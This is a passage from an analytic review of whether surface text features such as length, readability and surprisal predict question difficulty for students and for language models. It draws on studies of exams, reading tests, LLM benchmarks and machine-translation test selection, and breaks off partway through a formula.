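| Average sentence length | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The networks in the first two rows have the same design and were trained on about the same amount of text, so the drop from 0.57 to 0.25 on Newsela must come from the kind of text. BERT, an early Google language model, was trained mostly on books and encyclopaedia articles for adults, and it predicted the articles for children worse than those for adults. That would explain the −0.67. Training text may not be the whole reason, though, because BERT is also much larger than the other networks and predicts a missing word from the words on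 both sides of it.

Perplexity was the worst of all the measures here, while surprisal was the best in the eye-tracking study, but the two studies measured difficulty differently. Editors assign the levels, and they split long sentences when they rewrite an article for younger children, so the 0.91 for sentence length on Newsela may largely reflect how the editors worked. Martinc and colleagues raised the correlation on Newsela to 0.89 with a score that combines surprisal and sentence length. To compute it, they rank the words of a sentence from best to worst predicted, multiply each word's surprisal by the square root of its rank, and divide the sum by the number of words. Even if every word were equally surprising, this score would roughly double between a sentence of 9 words and one of 36, so it is partly a measure of sentence length.

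### Does harder reading lead to wrong answers?

The eye-tracking texts came with the same comprehension questions for the original and simplified versions. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies, including one of their own, in which simplification made reading substantially easier for adult native speakers but hardly changed how many questions they answered correctly. Fluent readers seem to compensate for harder texts by spending slightly longer on them, which children and language learners might not be able to do.

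Exam results support the same conclusion. Surface measures have some success on tests of English, which are the most favourable case for them. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 articles on predicting difficulty from text. In one of them, Loukina and colleagues (2016) extracted more than 100 linguistic features from the questions of English language tests, including word length, syntactic complexity and readability indices. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.50 with difficulty estimated from test-takers' answers.

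Such correlations can be converted into prediction errors. An analyst who knows only the average difficulty can predict it for every question, with a typical error equal to the standard deviation of the difficulties. If predictions are on the right scale and have a correlation of r with the true difficulties, their typical error is that standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²). For r = 0.50 the factor is 0.87, so using more than 100 features reduces the error by about 13 percent.

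Medical exams give weaker results. Ha and colleagues (2019) studied multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam for doctors. Razavi and Powers (2025) report in *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms* that the number of words correlated with difficulty at 0.05 and Flesch's reading ease at −0.01. Combining many linguistic features with embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text) raised the correlation to 0.32. The error fell from 23.65 to 22.45, the 5 percent drop that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.32.

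In 2024 the board responsible for US medical licensing questions held a competition to predict how difficult questions would be. It released 466 retired questions with their difficulties, and teams had to predict the difficulties of another 201. Bulut, Gorgun and Tan (2024), in *Item Difficulty and Response Time Prediction with Large Language Models*, report that only 15 of the 43 entries did better than a baseline that predicted the average difficulty for every question. The winning entry had an error of 0.299, against 0.311 for the baseline, a reduction of 4 percent.

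Bulut and colleagues' own entry shows that a predictor can look better than it is. They gave their model 882 features, including word and sentence counts, readability, measures of cohesion and embeddings from a language model trained on medical papers. On about 70 held-out questions, its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the true difficulties. On the competition's 201 questions, its error was 0.318, slightly worse than predicting the average difficulty for every question. They seem to have used the 70 questions to pick the best model, which would make its result on them too favourable.

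Entrants in the same competition also predicted the average time that candidates spent on each question, and 24 of 34 entries did better than predicting the overall average for every question. Bulut and colleagues suggest that this is because the time needed to answer a question includes the time needed to read it. That fits the eye-tracking results, since text features can help predict how long people read without being much help in predicting whether they then choose the right answer. The gains were again small, at least for Bulut and colleagues, whose error was less than 1 percent lower than that from predicting the overall average.

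The subject of the exam largely explains these differences. In a vocabulary test, much of a question's difficulty comes from the rarity of the word being tested. Candidates for a medical licence have read clinical prose for years. A longer case history takes them longer to read, but those who choose the wrong treatment mostly do so because they don't know the right one. Replacing the disease in a question with one whose name is equally common could make the question much harder or easier without changing any surface measure.

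Peters and colleagues describe an earlier review that also found that linguistic features are key to predicting the difficulty of language tests, whereas the topic or skill matters more in mathematics and medicine. For language tests, simple models that used linguistic features and readability did at least as well as neural networks. In other subjects, language models generally did better, though not always by much. On a social studies exam with five difficulty levels, a method based on the similarity in meaning between a question and its answer options chose the right level for 34.7 percent of the questions, compared with 32.1 percent for the baseline.

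Even in reading tests, much of the difficulty comes from features that readability formulas don't measure. Peters and colleagues also summarise a review of 13 studies of reading comprehension exams. Difficulty was associated with vocabulary and the density of ideas, but also with how closely the wording of the question matched the passage and how plausible the wrong options were. A question is easy if its key phrase appears word for word in the passage next to the answer, even if the rest of the passage is hard.

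### The reading tests of New York and Texas

*Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items* (Kapoor, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports much better predictions than any of these. It covers 1,076 multiple-choice questions on 170 passages from New York and Texas state reading tests for grades 3 to 8. The best model was trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with difficulty, and its error was 0.59, 36 percent lower than the 0.92 from predicting the average difficulty for every question.

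To see what the 0.77 means, one has to know how they defined difficulty. The states publish the share of students who answered each question correctly. This share averages about 60 percent in every grade, because older students read better but also get harder tests. A question that 60 percent of third-graders answer correctly is presumably easier than one that 60 percent of eighth-graders do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore took each grade's average reading ability θ from national norms and combined it with the share p of correct answers:

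easiness = log(p / (1 − p)) − θ

When p is 0.6, a third-grade question gets an easiness of 0.3 and an eighth-grade question gets −1.69. The adjustment is reasonable, and comparing questions across grades requires something like it. But a model can then predict much of the adjusted difficulty by identifying the grade a question was written for.

Kapoor and colleagues tested each source of information separately. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis using the plain share of correct answers. The text measures are about a hundred properties of the passages, including length, Flesch-Kincaid grade, word frequency and cohesion. BERT and Llama are language models whose embeddings represent the question, the answer options and at least part of the passage.

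| Information used | Correlation with adjusted difficulty | Correlation with share correct |
|---|---|---|
| State, grade and year | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Text measures | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Llama embeddings | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| All of these and test layout, with Llama embeddings | 0.76 | 0.35 |

State, grade and year alone predict the adjusted difficulty with a correlation of 0.72, although they contain no information about the text of any question. The text measures alone reach 0.75, very probably because they indicate the grade. New York's guidelines call for passages with a Flesch-Kincaid grade between 2.0 and 5.3 in grades 2 and 3, between 5.0 and 7.0 in grades 4 and 5, and between 6.5 and 10.3 in grades 6 to 8. The test developers use readability to choose the passages, so readability predicts the grade, and the grade predicts the adjusted difficulty. Adding all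 the other information to the text measures raises the correlation only to 0.77.

Differences between groups of questions can inflate a correlation. When Kapoor and colleagues checked the scale by using one set of national norms for the tests before 2020 and another for the later ones, the correlation rose to 0.96, but the error also rose, from 0.59 to 3.24. The two sets of norms had pushed the earlier and later questions far apart on the scale, so the model could get a very high correlation by telling the two groups apart.

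In the right-hand column of the table, where the grades no longer differ much, the correlation for the text measures drops to 0.11. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the share of correct answers has no fixed meaning across grades. But because the average is similar in every grade, the share still shows roughly how hard a question is compared with others in the same test. Noise in the answers is unlikely to explain the drop, because the shares come from the students of whole states. A more likely reason is that each passage has about six questions on average, and measures of the passage are the same for all of them, so they can't predict which question students will find hardest.

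The embeddings do better, at 0.30 and 0.35, perhaps because they include the question and the answer options. However, state, grade and year alone reach 0.29, so the embeddings may do well partly because they indicate which test a question came from. Some of the agreement may also come from questions on the same passage being in both the training and test sets, unless Kapoor and colleagues kept them together.

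Given the 0.77, someone with unlabelled reading questions for ages 8 to 14 could still use text measures alone to sort them roughly from easy to hard. But the result is little help in identifying the hard questions within the eighth-grade test. Many AI benchmarks are more like that test than like the mixed-age set, because their writers aimed all the questions at one level.

### A language model as the judge

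A language model can also read a question and estimate how hard students will find it. Its estimate is not a surface measure, since the model may work out the answer or recognise the skill being tested, but it is nearly as convenient and needs no answers from students. A model does not have to be very accurate to outperform human experts. Peters and colleagues cite a study in which experts' judgements correlated with difficulties from item response theory at as low as 0.38.

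Razavi and Powers, of the education company Edmentum, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of mathematics and reading questions from 1 to 100. They used 5,170 questions for American pupils from kindergarten to grade 5, each with a Rasch difficulty already estimated from pupils' answers. They gave GPT-4o the question, its answer options and its grade, and instructed it to consider factors such as the number of steps, the quality of the wrong options and the complexity of the language. They then converted the ratings to the Rasch scale. On 600 questions per subject that they had set aside, the converted ratings correlated with the pupil-based difficulties at 0.83 in mathematics and 0.81 in reading.

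Here too, the questions come from several grades, and GPT-4o knew the grade. The average mathematics question in the set-aside sample had a difficulty of −3.53 in kindergarten and 0.15 in grade 5, while questions within a grade typically differed from their average by about 1. From the averages and errors that Razavi and Powers give for each grade, one can work out how well the grade would do alone:

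| | Grade average alone | GPT-4o's rating | Model trained on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correlation | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics, error | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Reading, correlation | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Reading, error | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

In mathematics, the grade label alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the 0.83. Adding GPT-4o's rating reduced the error by a further 10 percent in mathematics and 17 percent in reading.

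The results for individual grades were uneven. Among the questions used to fit the conversion, the ratings accounted for 45 percent of the variation in difficulty in third-grade reading (a correlation of about 0.67), 2 percent in first-grade reading, and none in first-grade mathematics. Razavi and Powers suggest that the questions for the youngest pupils differ too little in difficulty for the model to tell them apart. It may also be that adults' ideas of what makes a question hard, which GPT-4o has presumably absorbed from its training text, are least accurate for small children.

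For the last column of the table, Razavi and Powers used a different method. They asked GPT-4o 20 questions about each mathematics item and 13 about each reading item, such as whether it required several steps, how plausible the wrong options were and how complex the vocabulary was. They then trained a statistical model to predict difficulty from these answers, the grade, the type of question and the word count. Its predictions had about 20 percent less error than the grade average in mathematics and 31 percent less in reading. Within single grades, its reading predictions correlated with the true difficulties at 0.62 to 0.82.

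These within-grade correlations are far higher than the 0.11 for text measures in New York and Texas, although the tests and the pupils differ. The wording of a question therefore seems to contain much information about its difficulty for pupils, but extracting it seems to require judgements about the skill and the answer options. Peters and colleagues, who included this article in their review, give 0.87 as the highest correlation in the articles they reviewed, but that figure depends partly on mixing six grades.

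The statistical model needed about 2,000 training questions per subject, with difficulties known from students' answers. The direct rating needed fewer such questions. Razavi and Powers chose GPT-4o from four candidates and refined the wording of their request by comparing ratings with known difficulties on 250 questions. They also fitted the conversion to the Rasch scale separately for each subject and grade. Someone with a new exam could ask for ratings from 1 to 100 and rank the questions by them, but could not tell whether the exam was more like third-grade reading or first-grade mathematics until some students had taken it.

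## Benchmark questions answered by language models

Surface measures could predict difficulty better or worse for language models than for students, because a model is trained on far more text than any child has read and may have no trouble with a rare word. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared several surface measures with the answers of thousands of models. The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and covered at least 4,354 models for each of the paper's six main datasets.

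### Thousands of models and a few stand-ins for difficulty

Kordi and colleagues fitted a one-parameter IRT model to each dataset separately. They then computed rank correlations between the fitted difficulties and proxies that other researchers had used, including question length in words and answer length in characters. Where the data allowed, they added the number of reasoning steps and the question's school grade or level. For one set of science questions, they also had expert ratings of easy, medium or hard, and two scales of cognitive demand.

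| Dataset | Content | Items | Models | Rank correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for all measures |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,319 | 5,870 | Reasoning steps 0.49 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 | Answer length 0.56, reasoning steps −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | Answer length −0.28, others mostly zero or negative |
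| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | Question length 0.42 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories | 756 | 4,433 | Answer length −0.13 |

Answer length correlated with difficulty at −0.14 in a smaller dataset of instructions to follow and at −0.17 in another smaller dataset of graduate-level science questions. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, including those with school grades and expert ratings.

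Question length is the only surface measure among these, and its only notable correlation is 0.42, on BBH. The two highest correlations, 0.56 and 0.49, are for answers and solutions. The 0.56 also needs some caution because Kordi and colleagues report it in their main text but describe the correlation for answer length as consistently negative in the caption to their full results.

Noise in the difficulty estimates can't explain the weak correlations. When Kordi and colleagues refitted the model with random subsets of the language models, as small as a quarter of them, the new difficulty rankings correlated at 0.998 or higher with the original ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many entries on such leaderboards are variants of a few base models, and a random quarter will include the same families. But two newer models that weren't used in the fit also did worse on the items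 ranked as harder. Faulty answer keys don't seem to be the reason either. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they found five wrong keys, less than 4 percent of those items.

More complicated IRT models were also tried. The four-parameter model placed questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because it could fit the failures with a low ceiling on success instead of high difficulty. The one-parameter model doesn't have this problem.

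The changes of sign are harder to explain. They may occur because "answer length" means different things in different datasets. In mathematics, the reference answer often includes a worked solution, and a long solution suggests a lot of work. In MMLU-Pro, the answer is one of up to ten options, and a long option doesn't make the question harder.

The number of steps may also matter more in some kinds of mathematics than in others. In school arithmetic each step is easy, so most of the difficulty comes from doing several without a mistake. A competition problem may have a three-step solution in which one step takes an unusual idea. Still, in MATH the answer length correlates with difficulty at 0.56 and the number of steps at −0.08, which is odd because longer solutions should usually have more steps. Perhaps steps are hard to count consistently in solutions that different people wrote in different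 styles.

### Hard questions about easy passages

An earlier study, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, covers readability, surprisal and word frequency. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate and law school admission exams. They expected harder passages to lead to harder questions.

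For each question, they measured difficulty as the gap between the accuracy of people and the average accuracy of eight models. They repeated the analysis with human accuracy alone. These are the correlations over all the valid questions, about 3,900 in number:

| Measure of the passage | Human–model gap | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | −0.08 | −0.06 |
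| Syntactic surprisal | 0.000 | −0.01 |
| Lexical surprisal | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Average word frequency | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Syntactic surprisal is the part of a word's surprisal that comes from grammatical structure, and lexical surprisal is the part that comes from word choice. Only the correlations with the Flesch-Kincaid grade are clearly different from zero. People did slightly worse on passages with a higher grade, which narrowed the gap between people and the models.

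The gap is an awkward measure of difficulty because it is zero both for questions that everyone gets wrong and for questions that everyone gets right. Human accuracy doesn't have this problem, and its correlations are just as small. Human accuracy is noisy, since only three people's votes counted for each question, but even if noise had halved the correlations, the true ones would still be close to zero.

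The passages may have mattered so little because the hard questions required arithmetic, logic, or an understanding of places and times more often than the easy ones did. One hard question, about a passage from a school English exam, asked how old Mary Shelley was when she died. A reader probably has to find two dates and subtract one from the other, however simple the sentences are. Among the questions on which the annotators agreed best, the gap between people and models was largest for children's stories, at 21 points compared with 15 overall, and was average for the admission exams.

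All the measures in the table describe the passage, so the results don't rule out an effect of the question's own wording. They do show that choosing harder passages doesn't reliably produce harder questions. Sugawara and colleagues recommend choosing varied passages instead, because a passage's source affected the kind of reasoning its questions required.

### The long hard questions in medicine

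Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, found an apparent length effect in a medical benchmark and traced its source. They mainly studied how much accuracy models lose when the questions are in Swedish, but they also investigated what makes a question hard. They analysed 9,733 questions from ten existing datasets. The collection they used already had a hard subset, made up of questions that fewer than half of the models tested by its compilers had answered correctly. The hard questions had a median length of 61 words, compared with 27 for the rest.

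The compilers took about 100 hard questions from most of the datasets, whatever their size, so the hard subset does not by itself show that long case histories confuse the models. MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, supplies 27 percent of all the questions but only 11 percent of the hard subset. MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, supplies 3 percent of all the questions and 10 percent of the hard subset.

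Molavi and colleagues therefore reweighted the remaining questions so that each dataset counted for as much as it did in the hard subset. The difference in length disappeared:

| Feature | Hard | Rest | Rest, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median words in question | 61 | 27 | 65 |
| Average count of numbers in question | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Questions with laboratory values | 26.2% | 20.6% | 25.3% |
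| Questions with a case history | 39.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Average accuracy of open models in English | 30.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% |

The matched groups still differ by 42 percentage points in accuracy, but the hard questions are, if anything, slightly shorter.

Pooling questions from different sources can create a false length effect. Suppose a benchmark combines 900 factual questions of 20 words each with 100 case questions of 100 words each, and its compilers mark 50 questions from each source as hard. In the pooled set, half of the long questions are hard, compared with about 6% of the short ones. But all the questions from one source have the same length, so length can't explain why some of them are hard and others aren't.

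| | Factual questions (20 words) | Case questions (100 words) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 50 | 60 words |
| Rest | 850 | 50 | 24 words |
| Rest, with equal weight for each source | 50% | 50% | 60 words |

In the pooled data, the hard questions are on average two and a half times as long as the others, and length has a correlation of 0.44 with being hard. Weighting the two sources equally eliminates the effect.

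Pooling can also reverse the effect. If there are 100 factual questions and 900 case questions, still with 50 hard ones from each source, the hard questions average 60 words and the rest 96, so hard questions look shorter. They would still look shorter if they were 10 words longer than the other questions from their source, because their average would rise only to 70 words.

Length can falsely appear to make questions harder even without a quota. If case questions are harder because they test more specialised medical knowledge, length will correlate with difficulty in any pool that contains both kinds.

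The hard subset in the medical comparison contains only some of the hard questions. Molavi and colleagues tested 14 configurations of open models and found 1,300 questions that at most two of them could answer in both languages, but only 323 of these were in the hard subset. Most of the others were therefore in the comparison group, which would make a real difference in length look smaller. They made up only 10 percent of the matched group, however, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large difference. Hard questions may also be longer in some of the ten datasets and shorter in others, with the differences cancelling out.

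Pooling may also have affected some of Kordi and colleagues' correlations, even though they analysed each dataset separately. BBH is a collection of different tasks. One of its easiest items is a short logical expression using "not", "and", "True" and "False", while other tasks require much more text. The correlation of 0.42 for question length could therefore come from differences between tasks. MMLU-Pro mixes subjects, and its calculation questions tend to have short numerical options while humanities questions have longer verbal ones. If calculations were harder for these models, that alone could produce a negative correlation with answer length. Computing the correlations within each task or subject would test both explanations.

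Molavi and colleagues did find one kind of length that was related to errors: errors were more common when the models' own reasoning was longer. They divided the questions in each dataset into fifths by how many tokens a model generated before answering. Accuracy on the Swedish questions fell from 82.5 percent in the fifth with the shortest reasoning to 48.4 percent in the fifth with the longest. Differences between datasets can't explain this drop, because every fifth had the same mix of datasets. Reasoning length is not a surface measure, since a model has to attempt the question first, but measuring it does not require an answer key.

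### Difficulty for people and for models

A surface measure could track difficulty for people but not for models if different questions are hard for each. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, compared the two kinds of difficulty in mathematics. They had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of hard problems, and used a one-parameter IRT model to estimate how difficult each question was for the models. DeepMath also gives each problem a level on a scale for competition mathematics. The rank correlation between these levels and the estimated difficulties was 0.34, and it dropped to 0.28 when the fit included only the 11 Qwen models.

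A rank correlation of 0.34 is useful but not high. Roughly 62 percent of the questions in the half with the higher levels would also be in the harder half for the models, compared with 50 percent for a random choice. The models' average accuracy also did not fall steadily from one level to the next, even though averaging removes much of the noise from single questions.

Li and colleagues call the levels human-rated, which may overstate people's role, because a language model seems to have assigned them using a scale of difficulty for people. Whoever assigned them, the levels are ratings and don't record how people did on the problems.

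*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares language models with only five French speakers on French trivia questions labelled as beginner, confirmed or expert. Over all topics, the models' average accuracy fell from 60 percent on beginner questions to 48 percent on expert ones, so the labels had some value in predicting difficulty for the models. The five people answered questions on the topics that were easiest and hardest for the models. On the hardest topics, the people's accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance at every level. The models probably did so because their training included little text about these topics, which made even the beginner questions too obscure for them.

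*The Shared Word* (2026) reports that people and models both solved Dutch word puzzles more accurately when the answer was a familiar word, as measured by its frequency and by page views. Most other features of the puzzles had little association with accuracy. As in vocabulary tests, rarer words go with lower accuracy, but here the rare word is the answer, so measuring the frequency of the words in the question would miss it.

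Kordi and colleagues give examples of questions whose difficulty for students differs from their difficulty for language models. One question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of ARC for the models, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 both got it wrong.

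Another of the hardest items was a high-school question about the smallest sample that gives an opinion poll a margin of error of 2.5 percent. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the pollster needs 1,537 people, but 1,536 is also among the options. A solver who applies the formula correctly but rounds down will pick the wrong answer. By contrast, a postgraduate question about "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering" was among the easiest, perhaps because the name nearly reveals the correct option, which mentions short, intense pulses.

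*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) deliberately collects questions that are easy for people but that models get wrong. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each family built from a question that is easy to explain, simple to solve and surprising for a leading model to fail. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both questions are at most 20 words long, and the difficulty is in the picture, which text measures don't cover. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

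Kelly and colleagues selected questions partly because models failed them, so their benchmark shows that such mismatches exist but not how common they are. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, instead follows the principle that evaluators should ignore models' results when establishing whether people can solve a question.

### Easy training data and hard problems

The choice of difficulty measure also affects a dispute about whether models can learn to solve hard problems by training only on easy ones. This would be useful because correct answers to hard problems are expensive to collect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard test questions as models trained on hard data. Their measures of difficulty included school grade, expert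 ratings, question length and answer length.

This result is less surprising if such a measure hardly correlates with difficulty for models. Suppose that question length has a rank correlation of 0.2 with difficulty, and a researcher calls the shorter half of the questions easy and the longer half hard. About 43 percent of the "easy" half will be harder for the models than the median question, compared with 57 percent of the "hard" half. A model trained on the easy half has therefore seen about three-quarters as many hard questions as one trained on the hard half, so similar results from the two models don't show that the first has generalized from easy questions to hard ones.

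Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by IRT difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The benefits were mostly limited to groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest groups made the model worse at easy questions than it had been before training.

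Poor stand-ins for difficulty can't fully explain the dispute, because Hase and colleagues also used measures based on models' performance. Some of the ten groups that Kordi and colleagues used were also very small, with 117 questions each in ARC and about 76 in MuSR. They left two other datasets out of their main results because groups of fewer than 55 questions were too small for the models to learn from, and 76 is not much better. Their results on MMLU-Pro, with about 1,200 questions per group, are stronger evidence that learning from easy questions has limits.

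### Is the range of difficulty too narrow?

Most of the weak correlations in this section may understate how closely text statistics track difficulty, because benchmark writers usually aim all their questions at one level. A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is strong. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

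The size of this effect can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that two quantities have a linear relation with a correlation of R over a wide range of questions. Someone then selects questions by one of the two, which reduces its standard deviation to a fraction u of what it was. The correlation among the selected questions is

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If the difficulty levels of the DeepMath questions had half the spread of those of mathematics problems in general, the correlation of 0.34 that Li and colleagues found would correspond to 0.59 over the full range. This narrowing of the range is a serious concern for their result because they drew all their questions from a collection of hard problems.

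Selection explains the other results less well. In this simple case, it moves a correlation towards zero but never past it, so it can't turn a positive relation into the −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro. It also can't explain the results of Sugawara and colleagues, because at u = 0.5 a correlation of 0.01 would still be only 0.02 over the full range, and their passages already ranged from children's stories to law school exams. Kordi and colleagues used only problems from the hardest level of MATH, yet found their highest correlation in this dataset. ARC includes questions from at least third to eighth grade, yet grade correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. In the medical benchmark, the matched groups differed greatly in difficulty but not in length.

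A better test would use questions of widely varying difficulty that the same people wrote in the same format. If longer questions were clearly harder in that set, a narrow range of difficulty would be a good explanation for the weak correlations elsewhere. Combining easy and hard benchmarks would not be a fair test, because they also differ in subject and style, which could bring back the false length effect from the medical example.

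A narrow range may also partly explain why the text measures did so much worse on the New York and Texas reading tests once the differences between grades were removed. But anyone looking for the hard questions in a single benchmark has only that benchmark's range to work with, so the low correlation applies whatever its cause.

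## Choosing hard items before anyone has answered them

A test builder may have thousands of candidate items and room for only a few hundred. A text statistic that correlates even weakly with difficulty is useful for choosing among them, provided that no practical method does better. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) compared the available methods of estimating difficulty for machine translation, where the leading systems had become so good that most test texts no longer separated them.

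### A contest between predictors

The texts came from the 2024 test of WMT, an annual conference where many systems translate the same new texts and people score the results. The main comparison covers translation from English into eight languages and from Czech into Ukrainian, with 11 to 16 translations of each text. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. A second scoring scheme adds English to German and Japanese to Chinese, for a total of 11 language directions.

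Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty for a system as the score of that system's translation, so a low score means a hard text. For each system and language, they correlated a method's ranking of the texts with the ranking by score, then averaged the correlations. Because each comparison stays within one system, differences in quality between systems can't affect it.

They used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of texts and checks whether the method and the scores agree on which is harder. Without ties, it is

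τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A Kendall correlation of 0.2 means that two rankings order 60 percent of the pairs the same way. For weak relations, Kendall's correlation is about two thirds of Spearman's, the more common rank correlation, so a Kendall correlation of 0.121 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.18.

| Method | Correlation with difficulty |
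|---|---|
| True average score of each text (oracle) | 0.224 |
| Sentinel-src-24, trained on scores of earlier translations | 0.182 |
| Trial translations by four systems, scored by an automatic metric | 0.177 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| Rating by Command A, a language model | 0.104 |
| Rating by GPT-4o | 0.080 |
| Syntactic complexity (depth of the grammatical tree) | 0.080 |
| Random order | 0.003 |
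| Word rarity | −0.040 |

Length was the best of the simple counts, and word rarity did slightly worse than chance. Proietti and colleagues describe their rarity measure as an average of raw word frequencies, not their logarithms, so it depends mostly on the share of words like "the" and "of". Text length may also help explain the poor result, since a one-word text such as "Washington" has a high average rarity but offers few chances for mistakes.

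The two language models did worse than a word count, possibly because of their prompt. They were prompted to judge what level of language proficiency a translator would need and to look for features that affect reading difficulty, which is close to asking for a readability score.

Sentinel-src-24 also uses only the source text. Proietti and colleagues trained this multilingual language model to predict the scores people had given to translations at WMT conferences up to 2023, so its 2024 results are for texts it had not been trained on. Training takes about four hours on one graphics card, but it relies on years of human scoring.

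### Why even the oracle reaches only 0.224

No method that gives each text a single difficulty can get near an average correlation of 1 with systems that disagree about which texts are hard. Suppose one system does worst on text A, then B, then C, and another has the reverse order. Any ranking's correlation with one system is the negative of its correlation with the other, so the average is zero.

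The oracle ranks the texts by their true average score over all systems and target languages, so it shows roughly how well a single ranking can do. A second oracle, with a separate average for each target language, reached 0.301. Some texts are therefore hard to translate into one language and not into another, but most of the gap to 1 remains even within a language. Systems fail on different texts, and the scores are noisy. Most scores lie between 90 and 100, where a difference of a few points from an annotator can reverse the order of two texts.

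The highest achievable value is 0.224. Length reaches 54 percent of it, syntactic complexity 36 percent and Sentinel 81 percent. Length is therefore about 0.10 below the achievable maximum, although it is 0.88 below 1.

Proietti and colleagues also measured how well translators agreed on which texts were hard. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 agreed most, with a correlation of 0.221, and the other pairs of systems had correlations between 0.151 and 0.202. Sentinel's estimate from the text thus predicts a system's results about as well as another system's actual results do. Human translations had correlations of only 0.109 to 0.137 with those of the systems, so a text that a professional translates badly is only slightly more likely than others to be translated badly by a machine.

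### Picking the hardest quarter

For a test builder, the more relevant question is what happens to the scores when a method selects the items. Proietti and colleagues had several methods pick the hardest quarter of the texts:

| Selection | Average score | Perfect translations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 21.0% |
| Command A's rating | 83.0 | 16.1% |
| Longest texts | 82.7 | 14.1% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% |
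| Trial translations by four systems | 78.3 | 13.3% |
| Oracle | 74.9 | 13.3% |

Choosing the longest texts lowered the average score by only 1.7 points, compared with 5.3 for Sentinel and 9.5 for the oracle, but it removed almost as many perfect translations as the oracle did. A system has more chances to make a small mistake in a long text, so its translation is seldom flawless, but on average it is hardly worse than others. Selecting by length can therefore reduce the number of items with perfect scores, but it does little to find texts that systems translate badly.

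The averages also combine opposite results for different kinds of text. Choosing the longest quarter of the literary texts made the test as hard as Sentinel's selection did, with a score of 78.4 compared with 84.7 for a random quarter. Choosing the longest quarter of the speech transcripts made the test easier, with a score of 82.0 compared with 80.3 for a random quarter.

Length predicts difficulty much better under the second scoring scheme, which covers English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Its correlation there is 0.222, close to Sentinel's 0.246, although the oracle's is also higher, at 0.404. In this scheme the score is a weighted total of the errors in a translation, so longer texts automatically tend to score worse. If a system makes one error every 50 words, it loses one point on a 50-word text and four on a 200-word text, even though the two translations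 are equally good. Before concluding that longer items are harder, a builder should check whether the score is a total.

The organisers of WMT used an updated Sentinel to choose texts for their 2025 test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that they kept the news, social media and speech documents with the highest estimated difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand. The sampling discarded 90 percent of the speech documents. They had too few literary texts to select from, and these were the easiest. The best English-to-Czech score was 96.1 for literary texts and between 86.5 and 89.9 for the other three kinds. Literary texts had not been easier than news in the 2024 data, so the selection seems to have worked, but the evidence is weak because the English literary texts were two chapters of a single story. Kocmi and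 colleagues add that annotators who look for errors may give high scores to a translation that is correct but loses the author's style.

### Long texts and false difficulty

Sentinel still depends heavily on length. Its difficulty estimates have a correlation of 0.66 with text length, whereas the true average difficulty has one of only 0.22. Some excess is normal, because a predictor with limited information has to rely more on the information it has. For a predictor that makes the best use of its information, the expected correlation with length is

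correlation of true difficulty with length / correlation of predictions with true difficulty

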